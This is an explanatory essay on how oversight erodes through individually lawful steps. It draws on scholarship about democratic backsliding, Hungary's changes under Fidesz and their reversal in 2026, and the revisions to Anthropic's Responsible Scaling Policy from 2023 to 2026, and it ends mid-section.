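# Weakening AI oversight through individually lawful steps

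## What lawful erosion is and how scholars of democracy recognise it

Lawful erosion is the weakening of oversight through a series of steps, each of which the rules in force permit. For example, a parliament might lower the mandatory retirement age for judges, or an AI company might edit its policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities. Both acts are legal and may be sensible, since the old retirement age may have been out of line with the rest of the public service, and the old tests may have measured the wrong thing. An observer learns little from either act alone. The lower retirement age matters much more if the same parliamentary majority also picks the replacements, and the edited policy matters more if nobody outside the company can run their own tests.

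Lawful steps can weaken AI oversight, which is the ability of people other than those building or running an AI system to learn what it does, object, and get it changed or stopped. Political scientists and constitutional lawyers have long studied a similar process in governments, which they call democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defined the term as any weakening or removal by the state of the institutions that sustain a democracy, a definition broad enough to include military coups. Many writers now use the term more narrowly, for elected office-holders who weaken democratic institutions gradually and by legal means, and this is the sense relevant to AI.

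The legal route has become the usual one. Bermeo lists five elected leaders who suspended their constitutions in the 1990s, but only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) cites a study by Gero Erdmann of fifty-two cases of backsliding between 1974 and 2008, only five of which went all the way from democracy to authoritarian rule. Of the twenty-four more recent backsliding countries examined in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025), twelve became electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free or fair, and twelve stayed above the threshold for democracy.

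Bermeo argues that ambitious incumbents turned to lawful methods partly because outsiders had become better at punishing illegal ones. Donors cut aid after coups and observers watched polling stations, but neither would catch the lawful methods.

### What each account adds

Bermeo contributed the idea of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader stays in office and weakens the checks on that office one at a time, always through a vote or a decree that can claim a democratic mandate. In Turkey, one of the main examples, a 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional changes, and the president gained the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that supervises judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Bermeo explains that such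 steps meet little resistance because changes to electoral commissions or district boundaries are too obscure to bring crowds into the street, and because when judges or journalists protest on their own behalf, the government can dismiss them as special interests.

In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, Varol (2015) examines ordinary statutes rather than the constitution. Stealth authoritarianism is the use of laws that also exist in respected democracies to make incumbents harder to vote out. For example, Russia has a criminal libel law, and its officials can answer any critic by pointing out that Canada, Italy and the United States have such laws too. Telling abuse from normal use therefore requires looking at whom officials sue and how often, because the text of the statute does not show the difference. Varol adds that an opposition that wins power inherits the same tools and often has little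 incentive to give them up.

In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), Landau uses the title phrase to describe leaders who amend or replace a constitution in order to make the state significantly less democratic. *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the law and politics scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, focuses on leaders who use an election victory and valid legal procedure to remove the limits on their own power. Scheppele had coined "Frankenstate" in 2013 for a government assembled from parts that are each legal and reasonable but monstrous in combination.

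Huq and Ginsburg give the most exact account of how much erosion has to happen before the label applies. They call the slow process constitutional retrogression, and distinguish it from authoritarian reversion, the fast collapse that follows a coup or an abuse of emergency powers. Retrogression requires substantial decline in competitive elections, the rights to speak and associate, and the rule of law, all at roughly the same time. Each step towards it may be harmless or even justified when taken alone, so they argue that the system can only be judged as a whole. They don't set a numerical threshold for retrogression, and accept that some cases will be disputed.

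Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional lawyer, had described a milder practice in *Constitutional Hardball* (2004), in which people make moves that are clearly legal but break the unwritten understandings that usually restrain them. Hardball doesn't require a would-be autocrat, and both sides can use it. Redistricting in the United States is an example. In *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, an interview by Gultasli, Huq described Republican-controlled states redrawing their electoral districts to favour their own party and Democratic-controlled states responding in the same way. On his account, the result is a map with very few competitive seats, which both parties reached by formally legal means.

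These accounts differ on whether intent is part of the definition. Landau's definition includes a purpose, and Varol's refers to "anti-democratic ends". Huq and Ginsburg define retrogression by its effects alone. Bermeo goes further and says that backsliding sometimes happens when people intend to deepen democracy, for instance when groups excluded by the old institutions demand new ones. An effect-based definition seems better suited to AI, since outsiders can often find out what a company or a legislature changed, but rarely why.

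### Seven warning signs

Late recognition is harmful because democracies often recover slowly from erosion. *Time, Space and Information*, Rogers's report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, cites a finding that nearly 90 per cent of the democracies that began to recover since 1994 had not regained their earlier level within five years. The literature supports seven signs that might help observers recognise erosion earlier.

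1. Capture of the referees. Referees are the bodies that judge or check those in power, such as courts, electoral commissions and media regulators. Bermeo, Scheppele, and Huq and Ginsburg all support this sign, and Rogers catalogues the methods: a new body that the majority can fill from scratch, extra seats that dilute the sitting members, a lower retirement age that empties seats, or a transfer of powers to a more obedient institution. Tushnet's hardball belongs here too, wherever only custom stops a majority from adding seats to a court.

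2. A change to the amendment rules first. This is Landau's territory, and Bermeo supplies a clear case. Ecuador's 2008 constitution let two-thirds of the legislature amend it. President Rafael Correa's party won 73 per cent of the seats in 2013, and in December 2015 the legislature voted to eliminate presidential term limits.

3. Legal burdens on critics. Varol supports this sign with libel suits and with prosecutions for non-political crimes such as tax evasion. Huq and Ginsburg add the regulation of campaign groups. A 2012 Russian law made foreign-funded organisations register as foreign agents, report every quarter and accept surprise inspections, and the first organisation that prosecutors charged under it was Golos, an election monitor that had exposed fraud the year before.

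4. Longer terms or mandates. Huq and Ginsburg are the main source. Before 1990, 36 per cent of attempts to get round a term limit used a constitutional amendment; since then the share has been about 75 per cent. Leaders used to ignore the limit more often, and now they usually change it.

5. Exceptions that become the rule. Rogers supports this sign with El Salvador's repeatedly renewed state of exception and with Turkey's emergency measures after the 2016 coup attempt. A declaration of emergency is a weak signal taken alone, because, on figures that Huq and Ginsburg cite, at least 137 countries made one between 1985 and 2014. Renewal is the thing to watch.

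6. Valid rules with a bad joint effect. Scheppele's "Frankenstate" is the source of this sign, and Huq and Ginsburg give the neatest example. In December 2015 the Polish parliament told the Constitutional Tribunal to sit with at least thirteen of its fifteen judges, to decide by a two-thirds vote, and to take cases in order of arrival. Fewer than thirteen judges then had an undisputed appointment, partly because the president had refused to seat some of them. Under the new rules the tribunal could not even hear a challenge to the new rules.

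7. Fast or unannounced change. Rogers describes governments that speed up lawmaking so that nobody has time to scrutinise it, and Bermeo notes that Turkey's parliament passed more than five hundred laws in the governing party's first two years. In AI policy the unannounced version is the silent revision: a material change to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. The term implies nothing about motive.

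The seventh sign is compatible with slow erosion, because each step can be quick while the whole takes years. This combination is hard on opponents. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) name three causes of backsliding: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of the abuses, which divides and disorients the opposition.

Two of the scholars behind these signs distrust checklists. Varol argues that the checklists of democracy-promotion programmes gave cover to governments that met every item while quietly reducing competition, and Scheppele attacked governance checklists in her "Frankenstate" article for much the same reason. A tally of signs could also wrongly flag healthy governments, which show some of them all the time. Varol thinks sporadic use of stealthy methods in an established democracy need not cause alarm.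 So the signs are better used as reasons to examine the surrounding rules than as a score.

### The defences on offer

The same literature proposes defences, including institutions to build in advance and actions opponents can take once erosion has begun.

| Defence | Source |
|---|---|
| Entrenchment: some rules are harder to change than others, or nobody may amend them at all | Landau |
| Courts that can strike down an amendment as unconstitutional | Landau |
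| Bans on anti-democratic parties | Landau |
| International agreements that penalise members for abandoning democracy | Landau |
| "Pause buttons" that let the opposition delay a rushed measure | Rogers |
| Cross-party consent before a government may use an urgent procedure | Rogers |
| Cross-party appointments to courts and regulators | Rogers |
| Power spread over many institutions, so that nobody can capture them all at once | Rogers |
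| Guaranteed public access to government information | Rogers |
| A professional civil service that applies written rules | Huq and Ginsburg |
| Bright lines: limits so clear in advance that everyone can see a breach and respond together | Huq and Ginsburg, on the cost of lacking one |
| Early coalitions against the leader or party responsible | Kaufman |
| Outside incentives, such as aid that stops after an abuse | Bermeo |

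### The layers of AI oversight

Different people control each of the checks on an AI system, and these checks are more scattered than the courts, legislature, elections and press that check a government.

Company policy is the layer nearest the technology. Many leading developers publish a frontier safety framework describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The company writes this framework and can generally rewrite it. The corporate charter, which sets out the company's purpose and how its directors hold power, is harder to change. Changing it normally takes a vote of the board and the shareholders, and sometimes the agreement of a public official. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

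Outside evaluators and critics include testing organisations, academics, journalists and former employees. Their work depends heavily on access, which the developer often grants and can withdraw, and on their freedom to publish without ruinous legal costs. Statutes and regulators can compel a developer to act, for example by requiring it to report an accident or let an inspector in. Legislators can also amend or postpone such laws, and in a federal country the national government may displace state laws on the same subject (preemption).

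The last layer is human approval of what AI systems do. A person signs off before a system pays an invoice, installs new software or refuses someone a benefit. Delegated oversight means handing that review to another AI system. It can result from many small decisions by busy staff, without a vote by any board or parliament.

The layers back each other up, so how much a change in one matters depends on the state of the others. If a company drops a test that a statute requires anyway, little changes. Dropping the same test could matter a great deal if legislators have just postponed the statute and outside evaluators have just lost their access. Huq and Ginsburg's insistence on judging whole systems therefore applies here.

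### Revision and erosion

All of these rules also need revising from time to time, because AI systems change quickly and a developer that never updated its safety framework would soon be testing for outdated problems. Bermeo notes that established democracies also routinely change their laws on elections, communications and associations, and that such changes are not in themselves antidemocratic. Loosening a rule is therefore not in itself erosion. Some rules should be removed, and Bermeo warns that people who defend every existing institution may end up protecting corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners.

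Huq and Ginsburg test their definition on a hard case, the New Deal, which greatly expanded the American federal government in the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt broke the unwritten two-term limit, tried to pack the Supreme Court, and created programmes that gave their beneficiaries good reason to support the governing party. At least two of the seven signs are present, the attempt to control the referees and the longer stay in office. Huq and Ginsburg still conclude that the New Deal was not retrogression, because elections stayed competitive, rights of speech and association did not notably shrink, and the governing party gained its advantage by handing out benefits rather than by shutting out its rivals.

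They expect some readers to dispute that verdict, because it depends on a baseline view of what the institutions are for. Huq told Gultasli that populist leaders have developed a constitutionalism of their own, which would supply a different baseline. For AI, the definition of oversight supplies the baseline. A revision counts as erosion when it leaves outsiders less able to learn what a system does, object to it, or get it changed or stopped, and nothing in the other layers makes up for the loss. By that standard, a developer could loosen a rule and still strengthen oversight, for example by replacing a broad promise that nobody can check with a narrower one that it reports on publicly.

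Any accusation of erosion therefore contains up to three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Comparing two versions of a document can show that it changed. Showing that the change weakened oversight requires comparing what outsiders could do before and after it. Showing that anyone intended to weaken oversight requires evidence of motive, such as internal messages or testimony. Bermeo observes that a bad purpose is often difficult to prove, even when a government has rewritten its laws openly.

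Waiting until all of this is settled can make the threat harder to stop. Kaufman describes this problem for parties facing an illiberal movement that has not yet won office. While the movement is small, many coalitions could stop it, but the threat is unclear and rival parties have little incentive to join forces. By the time the danger is obvious, the movement has more to offer potential allies and its opponents have fewer ways to keep it out of office.

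## Hungary after 2010, and why opponents did not stop it

Opponents of Viktor Orbán faced this problem of timing while his party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 until 2026. In its first two years, Fidesz rewrote most of the rules that limited it, nearly always by votes that Hungarian law allowed. Kaufman dates the country's decline to 2011–17 and lists Hungary among the backsliders that became electoral autocracies. Voters removed Fidesz in April 2026, so it is now also possible to see which of its changes a successor can undo, and how.

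### The steps, and what each made possible

The changes in Hungary began with a free election in 2010. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index's country report, BTI (2026), attributes the result to widespread anger at the previous coalition, after a scandal over a prime minister's speech in 2006 and the financial crisis of 2008. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 per cent of the list vote, but an electoral law of 1989 favoured the largest party and gave them 263 of 386 seats, or 68 per cent. Hungary's parliament has one chamber, and the constitution then in force let two-thirds of its members amend any article. The two parties could therefore change the constitution without anyone else's consent.

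The last obstacle to Fidesz writing a constitution alone was a clause that an earlier coalition had added in the 1990s. It required four-fifths of MPs to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. However, the clause itself had only the ordinary protection, so two-thirds of MPs could delete it, and in July 2010 they did. The deletion took away no right and closed no institution, so it was hard to organize a protest against it.

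Parliament adopted the new constitution, the Fundamental Law, in April 2011, about five weeks after governing-party MPs submitted the draft and without a referendum. It made wide use of cardinal laws, statutes that only a two-thirds vote can change. Hungary already had such laws, but OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that Fidesz greatly extended the subjects they covered, which came to include fiscal policy, state assets and sales of farmland. A Budget Council staffed by Fidesz appointees could also veto the budget, and a veto could lead to the dissolution of parliament. A later government with an ordinary majority would therefore not have controlled its own finances. Orbán told an Austrian newspaper in 2011 that on economic matters he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments, which is unusually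 direct evidence that he wanted to bind his successors, though not that he wanted to end democracy.

Fidesz changed both the Constitutional Court and the ordinary courts. In 2010 it abandoned the rule that gave each parliamentary party an equal voice in nominating constitutional judges, and it stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most laws on public finances. In 2011 it enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen. The new constitution and an accompanying statute then cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed nearly a tenth of the judiciary within a year, including many court presidents. The head of a new judicial office, elected by two-thirds of parliament for nine years, had a large say in who replaced them. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court and a critic of these changes, lost his post three and a half years early when parliament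 reorganised the court.

By 2013, judges Fidesz had chosen held a majority on the Constitutional Court. That March, parliament added to the constitution several provisions that the court had struck down, and barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) recounts that the government, which had earlier lowered the age limit for judges to remove senior ones, lifted it in 2013 so that five constitutional judges it preferred could stay.

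The media laws, passed in 2010 before the new constitution, created a Media Council that licenses broadcasters and can fine news outlets. Parliament elects its five members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority, and Fidesz nominated all of the first five. Their terms would run past the 2014 and 2018 elections, whoever won. In September 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government. The station lost its frequency when the licence expired in February 2021. The owners of more than four hundred pro-government outlets had given them to a single foundation, KESMA, in 2018, and a government decree exempted the merger from competition review.

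The electoral law of December 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats and filled 106 of them from single-member districts. It also abolished the second round of voting, in which a divided opposition could have united behind its strongest candidate. The law set the district boundaries itself, so redrawing them took a two-thirds vote. The Center for American Progress's *How Democracies Defend Themselves Against Authoritarianism* describes the new map as a way of locking in Fidesz's advantage. The law also introduced winner compensation. Many mixed electoral systems add votes cast for losing district candidates to their parties' national lists, to make the result more proportional. Hungary began adding the winners' surplus votes as well, which makes the result less proportional.

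In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list vote and 133 of the 199 seats, exactly enough for a two-thirds majority. Its share of the vote had fallen by about eight points since 2010, but it could still amend the constitution, choose judges and fill the Media Council on its own.

### How ordinary rules combined

Scheppele's "Frankenstate" describes this system. Most of its parts have counterparts in respected democracies. Britain elects every MP in single-member districts with one round of voting, and in many American states the legislature draws the districts. France and Spain have classes of law that need more than an ordinary majority. In Germany, each chamber of parliament elects half of the constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote for twelve-year terms. Hungary's constitutional judges also served twelve-year terms until this year.

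The German rule protects the court because proportional voting almost never gives one party two-thirds of the seats, so rival parties have to agree on a candidate. Hungary combined a similar rule with an electoral law that could give one party two-thirds of the seats for less than half the vote. The governing party could then choose alone, and the rule meant to force compromise stopped any later government with a smaller majority from correcting the choice. Long terms made this worse. A nine-year term shields a regulator from political pressure if several parties chose its members, but if one party chose them all, the main effect is to preserve that party's influence after it loses an election.

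The Hungarian government could answer a complaint about almost any single rule by naming a democracy that had the same one. Critics had to explain how four or five statutes worked together, which was a harder argument to make in public and in court.

### What the European Union tried

The European Commission first relied on infringement cases, in which it sues a member state for breaking a specific EU law. It won several, including the three described here, but Hungary still kept much of the practical result. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the lower retirement age for judges was unlawful. The case rested on age discrimination in employment because that was the EU rule that fitted. Hungary responded by phasing in a retirement age of 65 and offering the judges reinstatement or compensation, but those who returned could not reclaim court presidencies that someone else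 now held. In 2014 the same court ruled that Hungary had unlawfully ended the term of its data protection commissioner, who received compensation but did not get the job back. By the time the court ruled in 2020 against a law aimed at the Central European University, the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

Article 7 of the EU treaty is meant to deal with whole systems. The European Parliament started the procedure against Hungary in September 2018. Four-fifths of the member states must agree to find a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Before a country's voting rights can be suspended, all the other members must find that a breach exists. Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, had promised to block such a finding against Hungary. Ministers held hearings for years without taking even the first vote. The procedure put Hungary's record on the agenda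 but had no other visible effect.

The EU obtained a real reform from a reluctant Hungarian government by withholding money, but both sides could also use the money to bargain. In December 2022 EU governments suspended about €6.3 billion of Hungary's regional funding under a new regulation that ties payments to the rule of law, and the Commission made pandemic recovery money depend on a list of reforms. Hungary passed a law in 2023 that strengthened its judges' self-governing council, and that December the Commission gave Hungary access to about €10 billion. The release came a day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to veto membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament later sued the Commission over it.

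Withholding EU money worked far faster on the next government. A minister said in August 2026 that Hungary had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation to meet the EU's conditions, according to Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026). The EU ended the curbs on regional funding in October, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026). In November the Commission found that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for €10 billion in recovery money, and Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) quoted sources who expected only a "minimal" penalty for the unmet condition. The new prime minister had campaigned on bringing the funds home, so the government already wanted to move in the direction the conditions required.

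### The April 2026 election and what has changed since

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 53.18 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to the official final count reported by CGTN (2026). Orbán congratulated Magyar the same night, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, the constitutional scholar Sadurski (2026) points out that the result was close to that of 2022 with the parties' positions reversed. In 2022 Fidesz won 67.8 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote, while the main opposition alliance won 28 per cent of the seats with 37 per cent of the vote. In 2026 Fidesz won 26 per cent of the seats with 38 per cent of the vote. The main difference was turnout, which rose from 69.6 to 79 per cent.

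The rules that had protected Fidesz's changes for sixteen years gave its opponents the means to reverse them, because the electoral law rewards the largest party, whichever party that is. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reported a calculation by the think tank Political Capital that Tisza would have reached two-thirds of the seats even without winner compensation. A fully proportional system, however, would have given Tisza only a little over half the seats, which was enough to form a government but not to change the cardinal laws, the long appointments or the constitution.

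Tisza used them quickly. In June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which rules out Orbán. On 13 July it passed the seventeenth amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). OSW gives the fullest account of the amendment. It took fiscal policy, public finances, state assets and farmland out of the cardinal laws and abolished the Budget Council's veto. It restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws and let the court's judges elect their own president again. It also cut the judges' terms from twelve years to nine and restored an age limit of 70, which removed four of the fifteen, including the court's president. The amendment barred anyone from serving more than twelve years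 as an MP, and it ended the term of the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024. To replace him, Tisza nominated András Baka, the judge who had lost the Supreme Court presidency under Orbán.

Other changes needed no amendment. The government replaced the managers of the public broadcaster, suspended its news programmes for several days, and announced an end to state advertising in KESMA's outlets. It also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents regarded as a tool for intimidating critics, as ABC News reported.

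Several of these methods resemble the ones whose damage they are meant to repair. Human Rights Watch objected that the public had only five days to comment on the seventeenth amendment, and compared its age limit with the retirement law of 2011. It also noted that the constitution already allowed the president to be impeached, but that the Constitutional Court would have conducted the impeachment. According to OSW, supporters answered that slower methods would have left the old governing camp in control of institutions after it had lost its majority. Sadurski describes the approach as fighting fire with fire and does not predict how it will end.

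The amendment's effects are mixed. Restoring the court's review of budgets and shrinking the cardinal laws both reduce the power of any one majority, including Tisza's. Removing a head of state mid-term by rewriting the constitution does not, and a later two-thirds majority could cite it as a precedent. The age limit is harder to classify because it restores a rule from before 2012 but also removed a particular court president whom the prime minister wanted gone.

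As of early December 2026, the two largest pieces of Orbán's system, the Fundamental Law and the electoral law, were still in force. On 4 December the government published a draft law on how to write a new constitution. A 40-member body would assist the process, and *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (Molnár 2026) lists who would nominate its members: the governing party 10, opposition groups in parliament 6, parties outside parliament 4, civil organisations 7, law faculties and research bodies 10, and the bar, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor one each. Citizens can comment until 15 January, and a referendum would follow. Magyar expects the work to take a year and has said that the next election will run under new rules. In July, *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* (Tüske 2026) reported that Tisza had promised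 a more proportional system that would make two-thirds majorities less likely. If Tisza keeps that promise, it will give up the advantage that Fidesz always kept and that made the rest of Orbán's system possible.

Even so, laws are the easier part to reverse. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that after four terms of Fidesz rule, veto players are entrenched, the courts and media have been reshaped, and people have abandoned democratic habits.

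### Why small steps met little resistance

Tens of thousands of Hungarians marched against the new constitution in Budapest in January 2012. But resistance was sporadic and usually came from the group that a given law had harmed, and Fidesz won three more elections. Political scientists have built formal models of why opponents fail to stop such changes even in countries where most people value democracy. The models describe four mechanisms, and there are traces of each in Hungary.

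Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) treats stopping a ruler's abuses as a coordination problem. In the model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens. Either group can challenge the ruler at some sacrifice, but a challenge succeeds only if both join it. The ruler can therefore abuse one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has no reason to make that sacrifice for someone else. The abused group expects no help, so it gives in. In another stable outcome, each group defends the other because it expects the same in return, and the ruler doesn't attempt the abuse. To reach that outcome, the groups need to agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, but they often disagree because their interests differ. Weingast's solution is a constitution or pact that defines abuse clearly enough for everyone to react to the same event.

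Fidesz's measures affected judges in one year and broadcasters in another, and no single measure was an obvious point at which to act. But coordination among opponents would not have been enough alone. In 2022 most of the opposition united behind one candidate for prime minister and lost by 17 points.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, focuses on citizens' uncertainty about a leader's aims. In its model, citizens would remove a would-be autocrat if they could identify one, but an ordinary reformer and a hidden autocrat may propose the same first measures. Citizens who want those measures for their own sake would lose out by removing a genuine reformer, so they give the leader the benefit of the doubt. By the time a later measure makes the leader's aims clear, the leader may be too secure to remove. Hungarian voters in 2010 had some reason for reassurance, since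 Orbán had been prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and had left office after losing an election.

Grillo and Prato (2023), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model how a leader can gain approval by breaching democratic norms. They assume that people judge a leader partly against what they expected. A leader who threatens a serious breach lowers those expectations. If the leader then goes only part of the way, citizens are relieved, and approval can rise above where it would have been without any breach. This depends on citizens disliking the breach, since otherwise they would feel no relief. In 2012 Orbán described a similar tactic in his dealings with European critics, which he called a "peacock dance", in which a government accepts some demands to look cooperative while refusing the others. The judges' retirement age went from 70 to 62 and then, after the court case, towards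 65. That looks like a concession compared with 62, although judges still had to leave five years earlier than before 2012. However, Orbán's tactic was aimed at officials in Brussels, so it illustrates the model without testing it on voters.

*Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) models an incumbent who takes successive steps that each make losing office a little less likely. In the model, this can succeed in two ways. Citizens may like the incumbent enough to accept the erosion knowingly, or they may not notice it, because each step is small or technical, until voting the incumbent out has become very difficult. Winner compensation is a good candidate for the second route, stealth, since few voters could have explained it.

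### An experiment on what voters will punish

Citizens may fail to notice democratic erosion, or they may notice it and accept it. Graham and Svolik (2020) tested the second possibility in *Democracy in America?* They asked about 1,700 American voters to choose between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a party, positions on economic and social policy, and personal details such as age and profession, all assigned at random. Some also held an undemocratic position, such as support for closing polling stations in areas that favour the other party or for ignoring court rulings by judges whom that party had appointed. Random assignment made candidates with and without an undemocratic position alike on average in other respects, so the researchers could measure how many votes candidates lost by holding one.

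A candidate who took such a position lost about 11.7 per cent of the vote share on average. But real voters rarely choose between candidates who are otherwise alike. Graham and Svolik estimate that only about 3.5 per cent of voters would abandon their own party's candidate for the other side's because of an undemocratic position. Voters with strong party loyalties or extreme policy views were less willing to punish undemocratic positions, and all voters became less willing as the candidates' platforms moved further apart.

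The researchers also studied a real event. The day before a special election in Montana in 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers compared those votes with the ones cast on election day to see how voters reacted to the news. The results were consistent with the survey.

These results are American. Respondents also lose nothing by choosing between invented candidates, which if anything makes the low figure more worrying. They read each undemocratic position in a plain sentence, whereas Hungarian voters would have had to work out what a change to vote compensation meant. The experiment suggests that better publicity for small steps would help less than one might hope in a polarised country. Publicity would still matter in a close race, where 3.5 per cent can decide the result.

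### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why waiting can seem sensible at every stage. A leader plans six steps, each of which does 3 units of damage, for a total of 18. Opposing the leader carries a penalty of 5 at any stage. After k steps, opposition succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.1k, so the odds fall as the leader gains control. Success undoes all the damage so far.

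Someone who counts only past damage expects to recover 3k × (0.8 − 0.1k). If they foresee the whole plan, they expect to save 18 × (0.8 − 0.1k), because success would also prevent the remaining steps.

| Steps taken | Damage so far | Chance of success | Expected gain, counting past damage only | Expected gain, foreseeing all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
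| 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

For a person who counts only past damage, the gain from fighting peaks at 4.8, after four steps, and never reaches the 5 lost by fighting. At first there is too little damage to be worth a fight, and later the fight is too likely to fail. This person gets the arithmetic right at every step and still suffers the full damage of 18. A person who foresees all the damage should fight at once, for a net gain of 14.4 − 5 = 9.4, which shrinks by 1.8 with every step of delay.

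Few people have such foresight, and the citizens in Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg's model don't. Suppose an observer thinks the leader will either complete the plan or stop where things stand. Before the first step, opposing is worthwhile if the observer puts the chance of the full plan above about 35 per cent (5 ÷ 14.4). After four steps, a chance of about 8 per cent is enough because there is already so much damage to undo. But by then, even an observer who is certain of the plan can expect a net gain of only 2.2 from opposing. These calculations ignore the option of waiting one more step to learn more, which is sometimes worth taking.

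The bleak result for the backward-looking person also depends on the cost. If the cost were 4.5 instead of 5, that person would act after the fourth step, with a 40 per cent chance of success. Weingast's agreed line would help because people who expect others to object at the same moment can share the cost and are more likely to win.

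## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set itself a limit of roughly the kind Weingast recommends. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed dangerous abilities to test its models for, and Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards fell behind those abilities. This was the first frontier safety framework published by any developer. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

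The policy is voluntary, so Anthropic can lawfully change it whenever its board agrees. The company has issued nine versions, and in the fifth, version 3.0 of February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause. It nevertheless delayed training its next model nine months later.

### The nine versions

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog at the back that covers all nine versions.

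| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that more capable models require |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full tests every six months instead of three; general standards replace some detailed rules |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
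| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite: pause promise gone; risk reports and safety roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold reworded; Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
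| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff see the full risk reports; Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

The move from fixed rules to general standards began with version 2.0. Version 1.0 had required tests every three months, and Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months because it had found that the shorter one led to rushed tests. That is a reasonable ground for a change, but everyone can agree on whether a company has missed a deadline. By 2026, Anthropic's main test for the most dangerous abilities was whether a developer could make a "strong argument" that its models were safe, and people can disagree indefinitely about whether an argument is strong.

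### The pause commitment

Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (both 2025) open by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the sentence promising not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The changelog still describes the old promise in its entry for version 2.0, which refers to "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without such safeguards.

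In April, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. The company presented this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause, although the policy no longer obliged it to.

Outsiders could never have enforced the old promise in court, but they could have pointed to a breach. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without the required safeguards would have brought heavy public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators, and that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They expect a much weaker reaction to a published report in which the company calls the risk too high and proceeds anyway.

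### The competitor clause

The promise to pause had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund quote a clause in version 1.0 that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe through recklessness and AI could help prevent it.

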